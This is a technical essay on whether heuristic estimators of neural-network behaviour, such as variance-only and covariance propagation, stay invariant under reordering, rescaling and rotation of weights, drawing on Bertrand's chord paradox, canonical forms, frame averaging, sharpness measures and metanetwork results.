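They avoid this problem by requiring invariance only under chosen changes. For instance, we may want to allow replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green", but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". For finite spaces, they start with a set of prior distributions on each space and update it by moving to the closest distributions, measured by relative entropy, that satisfy the knowledge base. The resulting procedure is invariant under a faithful change exactly when the priors on the two spaces correspond under that change. To keep default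 independence, they use as priors all distributions in which the components of a space are independent. They prove that the procedure is then invariant under faithful changes that recode each component separately and under reorderings of the components.

Variance-only propagation behaves much the same way. It is invariant under rescaling and reordering the components but not under rotation, which mixes them. The theorem covers only finite spaces, so the comparison is only an analogy.

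### Bertrand's chords

Choosing a group of transformations can also single out one default estimate where there seemed to be several. The classic example is a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the 1880s. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius R, what is the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle?

A chord of a circle of radius R is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if its midpoint is less than R/2 from the centre. If we treat all distances from 0 to R as equally likely, the probability of a long chord is 1/2. If we fix one end of the chord and treat all directions as equally likely, 60 of the 180 degrees give a long chord, so the probability is 1/3. If we treat all positions of the midpoint inside the circle as equally likely, the probability is 1/4, because the inner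 circle of radius R/2 has a quarter of the area.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagines tossing long straws at the circle. The problem doesn't specify the observer's orientation or the circle's size and position, so he argues that a definite answer can't depend on them. Each requirement restricts the distribution of the midpoint:

- Under rotation, the probability density can depend only on the distance r from the centre.
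- Under changes of size, the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. This excludes the distribution behind the answer 1/3 but allows 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2).
- Under shifts of the circle by a distance b, a straw at distance r from the old centre is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one, where θ is the angle between the shift and the direction of the midpoint. Only q = 1 gives both circles the same distribution, so the answer is 1/2.

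Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted chord lengths well.

The result depends on the choice of group. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) holds that indifference requires only rotational invariance here, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then possible. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that even Jaynes's three symmetries together don't determine the answer. Suppose we throw a dart to choose the midpoint, then turn a straw around it until the chord is centred there. If the circle shifts, the dart stays where it landed, so the chord changes. Had we tossed the straw instead, it would stay in place and the midpoint would change. With the dart, invariance under shifts requires the midpoint to be uniform over the circle's area, which gives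 1/4. Drory also derives 1/3 from the same three symmetries, using a spinner that chooses an endpoint and a direction.

Symmetries of the weights are less ambiguous, because a formula such as W_in → W_in Qᵀ specifies how every weight changes. They can also determine a default, though not necessarily a correct one, as when the K = 1 rule treated all directions of the two-coordinate residual stream alike.

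A group of transformations can also be too large. Jaynes asks for the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, and 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. He suggests that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution satisfies all the invariances. For networks, a constant estimate still satisfies full invariance, but full invariance rules out efficient estimators that can always distinguish a very rare event from an impossible one.

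### Why reordering, rescaling and rotation are different

The hardness argument doesn't apply to reordering, rescaling and rotation. It compares the network for an unsatisfiable formula with a network whose weights are all zero. The two networks compute the same function, but no combination of the three operations turns one into the other, because each operation is reversible and leaves an all-zero network unchanged. An estimator can therefore be invariant under all three operations and still give the two networks different estimates. Covariance propagation is an efficient example.

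These symmetries are also known before anyone looks at the weights. Applying them takes little compute, since even rotating a residual stream requires only one multiplication per affected matrix. Their proofs are short and require no search through possible inputs.

Developers could also require an estimator to ignore units whose outgoing weights are all zero, or to merge two units with identical incoming weights, because both situations are easy to detect. They could also require it to apply the absorption law. But if NP ≠ RP, no efficient estimator that detects every single-input function can be invariant under all function-preserving changes, however many such rules developers add.

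## How can a basis-dependent estimator be made invariant, and at what cost?

Variance-only propagation keeps only d variances for a residual stream of width d, so it takes little compute and memory, but its estimates change when we rotate the stream. We can make the estimate invariant without rewriting the estimator, either by averaging its results over all bases or by converting every network to an agreed basis first. We can also require the basis as a separate input.

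### Averaging over a group

To average over a group, we run the estimator φ on every network in the orbit:

ψ(θ) = the average of φ(g·θ) over all g in the group.

Starting from another network in the same orbit gives the same results in a different order, so the average ψ is invariant. For rotations, the average is an integral with all rotations equally likely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, note that every compact group has exactly one such uniform distribution.

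For variance-only propagation we can work out this average exactly. The calculation does not come from a paper, but it needs only standard facts about random unit vectors. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the stream and u the weights with which a neuron reads it, so the neuron's true variance is uᵀΣu. A rotation Q with rows qᵢ gives coordinate i the variance qᵢᵀΣqᵢ and the neuron's weight on that coordinate the value qᵢ·u. The estimate is the sum over i of

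(qᵢ·u)² · qᵢᵀΣqᵢ.

If Q is uniformly random, each row is a uniformly random unit vector q, so the average estimate is d times the average of (q·u)² · qᵀΣq. We can choose axes along the eigenvectors of Σ, with eigenvalues λₖ. A product of coordinates of q averages to zero unless each coordinate appears an even number of times, so only the terms uₖ²λₗ · qₖ²qₗ² remain.

A random unit vector is a vector of independent standard normal numbers divided by its length. The average of g⁴ for a standard normal g is 3, and the average of gₖ²gₗ² for two different ones is 1. The length is independent of the direction, so qₖ⁴ also averages three times as much as qₖ²qₗ². If we call the smaller average c, then squaring |q|² = 1 gives 3dc + d(d − 1)c = 1, and hence c = 1/(d(d + 2)). Adding up all the terms gives the averaged estimate

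(|u|² tr Σ + 2uᵀΣu)/(d + 2).

In the two-coordinate example, the trace is 4, the true variance is 4 and |u| = 1, so the formula gives (4 + 8)/4 = 3. This is also the average of 3 + cos 4θ over all angles. For a neuron that reads the other coordinate, where the true variance is 0, the formula gives 1.

The estimate also depends on which quantity we average. If we insert the averaged variance of 3 into the Gaussian formula, the estimated probability that z exceeds 6 is 0.00027. Averaging the estimated probabilities over all angles instead gives 0.00047. Both procedures are invariant, but both estimates are well below the true probability of 0.00135.

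In wide streams, the average retains almost no information about direction. For a neuron with |u| = 1, it is a weighted mean of the average variance per coordinate and the neuron's true variance, and the true variance has a weight of only 2/(d + 2), or 0.4 per cent at width 512. In the earlier stream of this width with one very large coordinate, a neuron that reads that coordinate has a variance of 10,000 but gets an estimate of 59, about three times the estimate of 20 for an ordinary coordinate.

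The formula includes the right answer, uᵀΣu, but mixes it with another term, so anyone who has computed uᵀΣu could simply return it instead. Leaving uᵀΣu out reduces computation by a factor of about d. For large d, what remains is the average variance times |u|², which is what the K = 1 rule of Wu and colleagues computes.

Many groups have no such shortcut. Averaging over every ordering of 128 hidden units would take about 10²¹⁵ runs of the estimator. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* that researchers in this situation average over a random sample of transformations instead, so the result is no longer exactly invariant.

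Positive rescalings have no uniform distribution to average over. If a unit's scale is written as eᵗ, rescaling adds a constant to t. A uniform distribution would have to give the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Averaging over a limited range is possible, but the result still depends on the starting weights. In the earlier example of the K = 1 rule, rescaling one of two units by c gave an estimated variance of (c + 1/c)²/2, which is 2 at c = 1. Averaged over ln c from c = 1/10 to c = 10, the estimate is 11.9. If the same network starts with that unit already scaled up by 10, the same procedure covers c = 1 to c = 100 and gives 544.

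Frame averaging, the method Puny and colleagues propose, avoids both problems. It averages over a small set of transformations, called a frame, that depends on the object. If an object has frame F, then applying a transformation g to the object must change its frame to gF. This condition is enough for exact invariance, even when the group isn't compact. Their simplest example is a group that adds the same constant to every coordinate of a vector. Subtracting the average coordinate removes the constant, so the frame needs only one element.

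### Canonical forms for rescaling and reordering

A frame with one element gives a canonical form. For ReLU rescaling, we can divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length s, and multiply its outgoing weights by s. One pass from the first layer to the last is enough, because normalising a layer doesn't change the incoming weights of earlier layers.

This is the γ = 0 case of Pal and Rai's adjustment. If s and t are the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, they multiply the incoming weights by t^γ/s^(1−γ) and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor. Setting γ = 1 normalises the outgoing weights instead, and γ = 0.5 makes the two lengths equal. When γ is between 0 and 1, each adjustment disturbs those made in neighbouring layers, so the algorithm sweeps through the network repeatedly. It always converged within 200 sweeps in their experiments, but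 a proof of convergence exists only for γ = 0.5.

They tested the rules on 20 randomly rescaled copies of one image classifier. Without a canonical form, the prior precision their method selected varied by a factor of about 4 between copies, and some predicted class probabilities differed by 0.26. With one, the probabilities differed by about 0.000001. Across the values of γ they tried, the highest selected precision was about a third above the lowest.

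An estimator can depend on the choice of canonical form in the same way. Suppose two hidden units have variance 1 and incoming weights of length 1, and they feed into the next unit with weights 1 and 3. If the two hidden units are independent, the next unit's variance is 1 + 9 = 10. With normalised incoming weights, the K = 1 rule gives 1 · 10 = 10. With balanced weights, the second hidden unit has variance 3 and outgoing weight √3, so the rule gives 2 · 4 = 8. Each answer is the same for every rescaled copy of the network. If we instead scale each unit so that its estimated variance is 1, the rule always agrees with variance-only propagation.

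To make the estimate independent of the order of the units, we can sort them first, which takes about n log n comparisons for n units. We can sort lexicographically, comparing the units' first weights and using later weights to break ties. If two units are tied on every weight, they are identical, so their order doesn't matter. We can't sort by length because normalising the incoming weights makes all their lengths 1.

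Sorting can also make the estimate jump when the weights barely change. Suppose one unit's weights are (0.50, 3) and another's are (0.51, −2). Raising 0.50 to 0.52 swaps their order. If the estimator tracks the covariance of "units 1 and 3", it now tracks a different pair.

### Why canonical forms jump

No rule for choosing a canonical form can remove all such jumps. For example, a network with one tanh unit, c tanh(ax), computes the same function with the weights (a, c) and (−a, −c), so a canonical form must choose one of the two. As the weights move continuously along a half circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), a rule without jumps must either keep every pair or negate every pair, because switching between the two would cause a jump. In both cases it returns different pairs for (1, 0) and (−1, 0). But these belong to the same orbit, so a canonical form must return the same pair for both.

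Dym and colleagues prove that the same obstacle exists for larger groups. No continuous rule can put two or more units in a canonical order if each has at least two weights, although sorting is continuous when each has only one. There is also no continuous canonical form for n vectors in d dimensions under rotations and reflections when n exceeds d. This applies to a residual stream with folded gains, because rotating the stream multiplies every vector that a unit reads or writes by the same matrix, and there are usually more than d such vectors.

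A simple rule for a stream with two coordinates is to rotate it until the first vector written to it lies along the positive horizontal axis. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the first unit writes a tiny vector and the second writes (2, 0). If the tiny vector is (ε, 0), the rule leaves the stream unchanged and variance-only propagation gives 4. If it is (ε, ε), the rule rotates the stream by 45 degrees and the estimate falls to 2, however small ε is. This jump makes training on the estimates awkward, because the gradient doesn't capture it.

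Dym and colleagues restore continuity with weighted frames, which average over several transformations and make each transformation's weight fall to zero before it leaves the average. For 128 distinct units with 10 weights each, 1,270 orderings are enough. For rotations, their bound on the number of transformations contains the factor (d − 1)!, which makes the construction useless at width 512. *LexiCan* (2026) instead provably assigns a single representative to every set of points, even a symmetric one, but that assignment still can't be continuous.

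Discontinuity is also a disadvantage when researchers train a model on canonical forms. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) measure this disadvantage by the number of examples needed for every canonical form to lie within a distance ε of at least one example. For 100 points in a unit square and ε = 1/4, their results imply that lexicographic sorting needs at least 2¹⁰¹ examples, while 176,851 suffice for a model that is invariant by construction. Their bounds on generalisation error grow with this number and are never better for canonical forms than for group averaging, though they acknowledge that the bounds may not be tight. These results matter more for an estimator trained on many networks than for one that follows fixed formulas.

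### Writing the stream in special directions

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ are a natural basis for the stream. The activations are uncorrelated along them, so variance-only propagation returns the sum of uₖ²λₖ, which is exactly uᵀΣu. However, we need Σ to find the eigenvectors, and computing them takes on the order of d³ operations. For a single layer, computing uᵀΣu directly takes fewer operations.

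The conversion generally can't save work by using one basis for many layers. Suppose the stream is (2g, 0), where g has variance 1, and a block adds an independent number e, also of variance 1, to both coordinates. The stream becomes (2g + e, e), with variances 5 and 1 and covariance 1. A neuron with weights (1, 1)/√2 then has variance ½(5 + 1 + 2) = 4. Variance-only propagation in the first layer's eigenvectors ignores the covariance, so it incorrectly gives 3 for this network and every rotated copy.

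Eigenvectors are also ambiguous, because each one can point either way. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) notes that averaging over the signs of k eigenvectors takes 2ᵏ runs of a model. Variance-only propagation needs only one run, because it squares the weights, which removes the signs. When eigenvalues repeat, there are infinitely many possible eigenvectors, but the choice doesn't affect the variance either, because the activations vary equally in all directions that share an eigenvalue.

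When eigenvalues are tied, the choice of eigenvectors affects methods that assume more than a variance. The covariance matrix [1+ε 0; 0 1] has eigenvectors along the axes, while [1 ε; ε 1] has them at 45 degrees. If GA-AMLS used these directions for its independent Student-t distributions with 5 degrees of freedom, a tiny change in the covariance would change the excess kurtosis it assigns to the first axis from 6 to 3. *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) describes two remedies. One is to average over randomly drawn bases of the tied directions, and the other is to weight the data points so that the eigenvalues become distinct.

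We could also let the estimates determine the basis. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a canonicalised network remains continuous. A simple continuous rule is to report the highest estimate over all rotations. If Σ is correct, the eigenvector basis gives the true variance, so the maximum is never below it. This might suit a cautious developer, but the search covers d(d − 1)/2 parameters, and the rule breaks linearity. In the two-coordinate example, the estimates for the two neurons are 3 + cos 4θ and 1 − cos 4θ, which add up to the correct total of 4 at every angle. Their maxima, 4 and 2, add up to 6, while their averages over all angles, 3 and 1, still add up to 4.

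Covariances can't distinguish between directions once we have whitened the activations, because every direction then has variance 1. Higher cumulants sometimes can. Suppose the whitened activations are a rotated copy of independent variables with fourth cumulants κₖ. Along a unit vector with components uₖ relative to the original variables, the fourth cumulant is

the sum over k of uₖ⁴κₖ.

Its size is at most the largest |κₖ|, which it reaches along the axis of the corresponding variable. We can therefore recover the variables with independent component analysis, which finds the most non-Gaussian direction, then the most non-Gaussian direction perpendicular to it, and so on. These directions rotate with the stream, and the presumption of independence holds exactly in this basis.

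The method fails for Gaussian activations, whose fourth cumulants are all zero. It also requires a table of fourth cumulants, which at width 512 has 512⁴ entries, or about 69 billion. We can avoid the table by measuring cumulants on sampled activations, but then the estimate no longer comes from the weights alone.

### Supplying the basis separately

Instead of fixing a rule for the basis, we can write the estimator as G(θ, B), where the columns of B are the directions along which it treats activations as independent. It computes with Bᵀu and BᵀΣB. If the stream rotates by Q and we rotate the basis with it, then

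(QB)ᵀQu = Bᵀu and (QB)ᵀQΣQᵀQB = BᵀΣB,

so G(Q·θ, QB) = G(θ, B). The list of variances inside the calculation stays the same too. Someone who receives the two-coordinate network rotated by 45 degrees, along with its original axes, gets 4. Someone who receives only the weights and uses the coordinates in the file gets 2.

This makes the assumption explicit but leaves open how B is chosen. Drawing B uniformly at random and averaging the results gives the group average. Computing B from the weights by an equivariant rule gives a canonical form. If the developer chooses B freely, they can manipulate the estimate as described earlier, even though G treats weights and basis consistently.

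Another option is to treat B as a heuristic argument. Wu and colleagues expect that estimators for trained networks will need extra input, probably the training trajectory, to find the structure that training created. A good basis could summarise part of that structure.

### Charging for a learned basis

A learned basis need not consist of perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to write each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that the strengths of these directions, called features, are closer to independent than the original coordinates are. If feature k has direction dₖ and variance vₖ, variance-only propagation gives a neuron the variance

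the sum over k of (u·dₖ)²vₖ.

Sparse features can still depend on one another. For example, suppose three feature directions dₖ lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and exactly one is active at a time, with strength 1 and equal probability. Each feature has variance 2/9, and the squared products (u·dₖ)² add up to 3/2 for any unit vector u in the plane. Treating the features as independent therefore gives an estimated variance of 1/3 along u, but the true variance is 1/2.

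The usual training objective, reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, stays the same when the stream and the dictionary are rotated together. But the dictionary that training finds can depend on the random starting point and on an optimiser that treats coordinates separately, so the estimate may still change under rotation.

A dictionary can also hold a lot of information. With 4,096 directions in a stream of width 512, it contains about 2.1 million numbers, or 34 million bits at 16 bits each. Marking which pairs of stream coordinates to track takes only 130,816 bits, and the estimator can compute their covariances from the weights. If the dictionary's size were not counted, it could contain enough detail to produce almost any estimate.

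ARC has suggested surprise accounting as a way to penalise heuristic arguments for the information they contain. The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of the probability that the estimator assigns to it. A good argument minimises the sum of its own surprise and the surprise that remains once the estimator has taken the argument into account. Suppose a logical circuit always outputs 1, and the default estimate for a 1 is 1/2. Learning that the last gate is an "or" rather than an "and" adds 1 bit of surprise and raises the estimate to 3/4. The surprise per input falls from 1 bit to 0.42, so the argument reduces the total surprise over two or more inputs.

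The same principle can apply to a learned basis. We count the bits needed to describe the basis, and keep it only if the better presumption of independence saves more bits than that. In the two-coordinate example at 45 degrees, the basis is a single angle, specified to 16 bits. Using it corrects the estimated probability of exceeding 6 from 0.000011 to 0.00135. This saves an average of 0.0074 bits per input, so the total saving exceeds 16 bits only after about 2,150 inputs.

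Surprise accounting has no rule for how many inputs to count. If the input distribution has infinitely many possible values, there is no obvious number, and a large enough number would justify almost any basis that helps. The required precision is also undefined, and storing the angle with 8 bits would halve its description length. If the estimator returns only an average, such as 0.80, we can't compute a surprise until we specify a probability distribution around it.

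The number of bits we count for describing a basis can also depend on the basis in which the network arrives. For the original two-coordinate network, the best axes are the ones the file already uses, so describing them takes no bits, while the rotated copy needs 16 bits for the angle. We may then accept the best basis for one copy and reject it for the other. To avoid this, we could count the same number of bits for every basis, including the one in which the network arrives. Or we could describe the basis by a rule such as "the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix", which is short and the same for all copies but requires extra computation.

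An argument's size can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down, or by its information gain, which is how far it moves the assumed distribution of activations. For two Gaussian activations with correlation ρ, the information gain from tracking their covariance is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. This is 1.2 bits at ρ = 0.9, but it is infinite for the rotated two-coordinate stream, where ρ = 1, even though a single bit is enough to specify that the estimator should track the pair. One could also count computing time, but there is no agreed rate for converting operations into bits.

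None of these measures counts what is already built into the estimator. If the estimator's program contains the dictionary, or an instruction to track all covariances, the argument can be a single bit that turns that feature on. A fair comparison would have to count the program as well, but there is no settled way to separate an estimator's default assumptions from the arguments it receives.

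## Has invariance helped other methods that predict behaviour from weights?

Researchers predicted networks' behaviour from their weights long before they had heuristic estimators. Many of these predictions also changed under rescaling or rotation, and we can compare several of them with invariant versions.

### Flatness of the loss

A network generalises well if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. According to an old hypothesis, this happens when the training loss is flat around the trained weights, so that small changes to the weights barely raise it. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If its eigenvalues are large, the minimum is sharp rather than flat.

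Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the symmetries of ReLU networks let us build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. The earlier network f(x) = c ReLU(ax) is enough to see this. Suppose that every training example has x = 1 and the target 1, so the loss is ½(ac − 1)² for positive a. At any minimum ac = 1, and the Hessian is

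[c² 1; 1 a²],

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + c². The larger eigenvalue is 2 for a = c = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10, c = 0.1. The second copy is 50 times sharper, although it computes the same function and therefore generalises equally well.

Pal and Rai cite a 2023 reply by Kristiadi and colleagues, who argue that such quantities become inconsistent when we ignore the metric. The metric is a matrix G that gives a small change δ in the weights the squared length δᵀGδ. If a rescaling turns the weights w into Dw, with D diagonal, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes D⁻¹HD⁻¹. If G changes in the same way, then G⁻¹H becomes

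(D⁻¹GD⁻¹)⁻¹ · D⁻¹HD⁻¹ = D · G⁻¹H · D⁻¹,

which has the same eigenvalues as before. In the example, we can start with G = I at a = c = 1. The rescaled copy then has G = diag(1/100, 100), and the eigenvalues are again 0 and 2.

However, someone who receives only the numbers 10 and 0.1 doesn't know this G. If they use ordinary distances, they still get 100.01. G is an extra input here, like the basis B in variance-only propagation. We can avoid this by computing G from the weights, for instance by measuring each change as a fraction of the weight it changes. This gives G = diag(1/a², 1/c²), and the eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at every minimum.

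However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that even invariant measures of sharpness predict generalisation poorly in modern networks. These measures correlated with generalisation in some narrow settings, such as one type of image classifier trained with a particular combination of data augmentations. The correlation disappeared when the authors compared all their models together, and it was much weaker for vision transformers even within groups of similar models.

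Heuristic estimators can have the same rescaling problem, as the K = 1 rule of Wu and colleagues does. The disappointing correlations between flatness and generalisation are less relevant to them. Flatness is only a proxy for generalisation, so even an exact, invariant measurement of it can predict generalisation badly. A heuristic estimator approximates the average output itself, and tracking more covariances or cumulants can make the approximation more accurate.

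The local learning coefficient of Lau and colleagues is a nearer parallel, because its exact value is invariant but its practical estimator need not be. The estimator samples weights around the trained weights w* and measures how much the loss rises on average. A penalty of (γ/2)|w − w*|² keeps the samples close, and this penalty uses ordinary distances in the coordinates of the file. If we approximate the loss of the one-unit network by a quadratic, their formula gives

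½ · ks/(ks + γ),

where s = a² + c² and k = n/ln n for n training examples. The exact coefficient is ½. With k = γ = 100, or about 650 examples, the estimate is 0.33 for a = c = 1 and 0.50 for a = 10, c = 0.1. Here the unbalanced copy happens to give the better estimate.

### Uncertainty from a Laplace approximation

Pal and Rai study the Laplace approximation, a method of measuring uncertainty. It uses a Gaussian over the weights with covariance (C + λI)⁻¹, where C measures the curvature of the training loss and λ is the prior precision. Rescaling the weights by a matrix D turns C into D⁻¹CD⁻¹ but leaves λI unchanged, so the sum doesn't transform the way C does.

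Their solution is to replace λI with a matrix Λ that transforms in the same way as C. The approximate log-probability of the training data is then, up to a constant,

log p(data | w) − ½ log|C + Λ| + ½ log|Λ| − ½ wᵀΛw.

The first term depends only on the function. Rescaling changes both log-determinants by the same amount, and they appear with opposite signs, so the changes cancel. The last term stays the same because (Dw)ᵀ · D⁻¹ΛD⁻¹ · Dw = wᵀΛw.

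Pal and Rai construct Λ by using λI for the canonical form of the network and transforming it back to the original weights. In the one-unit network, the balanced copy with a = c = 1 has λ = 0.41, so the copy with a = 10 and c = 0.1 gets a precision of 0.0041 for a and 41 for c. Both copies now have a predicted output variance of 0.83 at x = 1. The standard method gave 0.83 for the balanced copy and 1.00 for the other.

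Converting to the canonical form first brought a convolutional network's confidence closer to its accuracy. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It was right about 77 per cent of the time, but its average confidence under the standard method was only 53 per cent. The conversion raised average confidence to 64 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged. The calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.248 to 0.130. The weights were as training had left them, so the improvement didn't depend on artificial rescaling.

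Using the canonical form did not improve results for larger residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. Pal and Rai applied it only to the last layer of these networks, because batch normalisation breaks the full rescaling symmetry. The trained weights were already close to balanced. On ResNet-50, one of these networks, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer was 0.759 with and without the canonical form. After random rescalings that preserved the predictions, it rose to 1.036 on average without the canonical form and stayed at 0.759 with it.

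The canonical form makes the prior invariant but also changes it in other ways, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from invariance. The five versions that Pal and Rai tried on the simpler Fashion-MNIST images were all invariant, but their average negative log-probabilities ranged from 0.364 to 0.378. A heuristic estimator has no prior over weights, so it can't benefit from a better prior.

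Another of their experiments is more relevant to safety estimates. They compared two networks, with 64 and 128 units per hidden layer, by the approximate probability of the training data. The canonical version always ranked the narrower network higher. When they rescaled the narrow network strongly and the wide one slightly, the standard method reversed this ranking in all 400 comparisons, although the rescaling didn't change either network's predictions. Someone who used the K = 1 rule to decide which of two models is less likely to produce a rare harmful output could get a similar reversal.

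### Learned predictors of accuracy

A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and predicts a property of that network. The property is often test accuracy, which is an average over inputs, like the quantities a heuristic estimator predicts. Unlike a heuristic estimator, a metanetwork learns from thousands of networks whose accuracy is already known.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Navon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues built permutation symmetry into models that predict behaviour from weights in 2023, and that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues added rescaling symmetry in 2024. Most comparisons use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the prediction ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Without ties, τ = 0.92 means 96 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

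In 2024 Lim and colleagues tested four metanetworks on 10,000 small image classifiers. The fully connected one, which reads the weights as one long list, reached a τ of 0.389. The two that are exactly invariant under permutations reached 0.617 and 0.866. But the fourth, a convolutional metanetwork without exact invariance, reached 0.787, higher than one of the invariant models, so other design choices mattered too.

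Lim and colleagues also trained 10,000 classifiers with some weights fixed at constant values, which removes the permutation symmetries. The plain metanetwork's τ rose to 0.864. The two invariant metanetworks also improved, to 0.858 and 0.935, which should not have happened if permutations were the whole explanation. The authors suggest that other symmetries, or something unrelated to symmetry, may have made it harder to predict behaviour from the ordinary classifiers' weights.

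*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. In one task, each input network reproduces a single picture by mapping pixel positions to colours, and the metanetwork classifies the picture from the network's weights. In another, the metanetwork ranks convolutional ReLU networks by accuracy. The last column of the table is for a version of this second dataset that includes copies of the networks in which the authors reordered the units and rescaled them by random factors of up to 10,000.

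| Symmetries built in | Metanetwork | Picture class, MNIST | Picture class, FashionMNIST | Accuracy ranking (τ) | τ with rescaled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fully connected | 10.6% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| permutations | NP | 69.8% | 58.2% | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| permutations | HNP | 66.0% | 57.4% | 0.926 | 0.601 |
| permutations and scalings or sign flips | Monomial-NFN | 68.4% | 61.2% | 0.922 | 0.920 |
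| the same, with a quasi-equivariant layer | Monomial-NFN Quasi | 70.2% | 62.1% | 0.926 | 0.924 |

With ten classes, the metanetwork that ignores symmetry did no better than chance. Accounting for permutations made by far the largest difference. Adding scalings or sign flips helped on FashionMNIST but not clearly on MNIST. For the accuracy ranking, adding them made almost no difference on the weights as trained, but a large difference once the dataset contained rescaled copies.

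The advantage over a metanetwork that ignores symmetries also depends on the task. In ranking small transformers by accuracy, Tran and colleagues' fully connected baseline scored a τ of 0.866 for digit recognition and 0.879 for news classification, while a metanetwork that respects the symmetries of attention heads scored 0.905 and 0.910. Accuracy may be related to simple properties of the weights, such as their overall size, that even the baseline can detect.

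The method in the last row of the table relaxes the usual requirement that intermediate layers be equivariant. An equivariant layer F satisfies F(gθ) = gF(θ) for every symmetry g. Tran and colleagues require only that F(gθ) = g′F(θ) for some symmetry g′, which may depend on both g and θ. They multiply the output of an equivariant layer by learned factors close to 1, and a strictly invariant final layer removes the effect of any leftover symmetry. This raised τ from 0.922 to 0.926 with 4 per cent more parameters, while enlarging the original model by 69 per cent raised it only to 0.923. The gain is small, but it fits the earlier point that an invariant estimate doesn't need equivariant steps.

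### Networks of different widths

The symmetries so far leave the number of units unchanged, but Ma and colleagues also consider a change that makes the network wider. It replaces every hidden unit with k copies and divides each copy's outgoing weights by k. The function stays the same, and they modified existing metanetworks so that their predictions do too. A further modification ensures that networks with nearly the same function get nearly the same prediction.

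They trained the metanetworks on narrow networks and tested them on wider ones, which they had trained separately rather than made by copying units. Both modifications improved the predictions on every dataset. When the input networks were trained under a scheme that adjusts initial weights and learning rates so that narrow and wide networks learn similarly, the scores stayed almost constant at up to 42 times the original width. With standard settings, the scores fell as the networks got wider, although less than without the modifications. Invariance under copying therefore helped even though the wide networks were not exact copies, but it helped most when training had made networks of different widths resemble each other.

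Variance-only propagation fails this test because it treats the copies as independent, as in Kuang and Lin's example of a network that averages copies of its input. Covariance propagation passes with the exact formula but can fail if it stops the series early. Take a ReLU unit with a standard normal input and an outgoing weight of 1, so that it contributes a variance of 0.341 to the next unit, and replace it with two copies that have outgoing weights of ½. With the exact formula for variances but only the first term of the series for pairs, the estimate is

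¼(0.341 + 0.341 + 2 · 0.25) = 0.295.

A method's prediction can be invariant under reordering, rescaling and rotation and still change when someone copies a unit, unless the method merges identical units first.

Invariance also reduces the amount of training data a metanetwork needs, because the metanetwork doesn't have to learn from examples that two networks are equivalent when they differ only in the order of their neurons. Propagation involves no training, so it doesn't get this benefit.

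### Shuffled activations as a model of independence

Another method uses activations instead of weights but makes the same default assumption as variance-only propagation. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studies a method for predicting whether a retrieved text contains the evidence a language model needs to answer a question. The method records an activation vector for each token of the text, counts the directions in which these vectors vary more than they would by chance, and scores the answer by how much of the answer lies in those directions.

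To estimate the eigenvalues expected by chance, the method shuffles each coordinate's values separately across the tokens. This keeps each coordinate's variance but breaks the correlations between coordinates. If S is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance matrix of the shuffled data is on average diag(S), the diagonal part of S. The method counts a direction if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue of the shuffled data, and stops at the first one that doesn't.

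The covariance of the two-coordinate residual stream (2g, 0) has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Shuffling changes neither, so the method counts no directions. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees keeps the eigenvalues at 4 and 0 but gives both coordinates variance 2, so the shuffled data have eigenvalues of about 2 and 2. Since 4 exceeds 2, the method now counts one direction.

Karasan found the same effect in five language models. Across 75 combinations of model, subject area and change of basis, the count changed for a median of 79 per cent of texts, and the final decision changed for a median of 26 per cent. As a control, he repeated the shuffling with new random seeds in the original basis, and none of 1,200 decisions changed.

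He also proves that no reference built only from the activations can preserve the distribution of every coordinate, remove all covariances between coordinates and also rotate along with the activations. In the example, the first two requirements force the reference covariance to be diag(4, 0) in the original basis and diag(2, 2) in the rotated one. But rotating diag(4, 0) by 45 degrees gives [2 2; 2 2], not diag(2, 2).

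Variance-only propagation has the same conflict, because it also keeps each coordinate's variance and drops the covariances. It can become invariant only if it stops keeping those variances, keeps the covariances too, or takes its basis from something other than the coordinates in the file.

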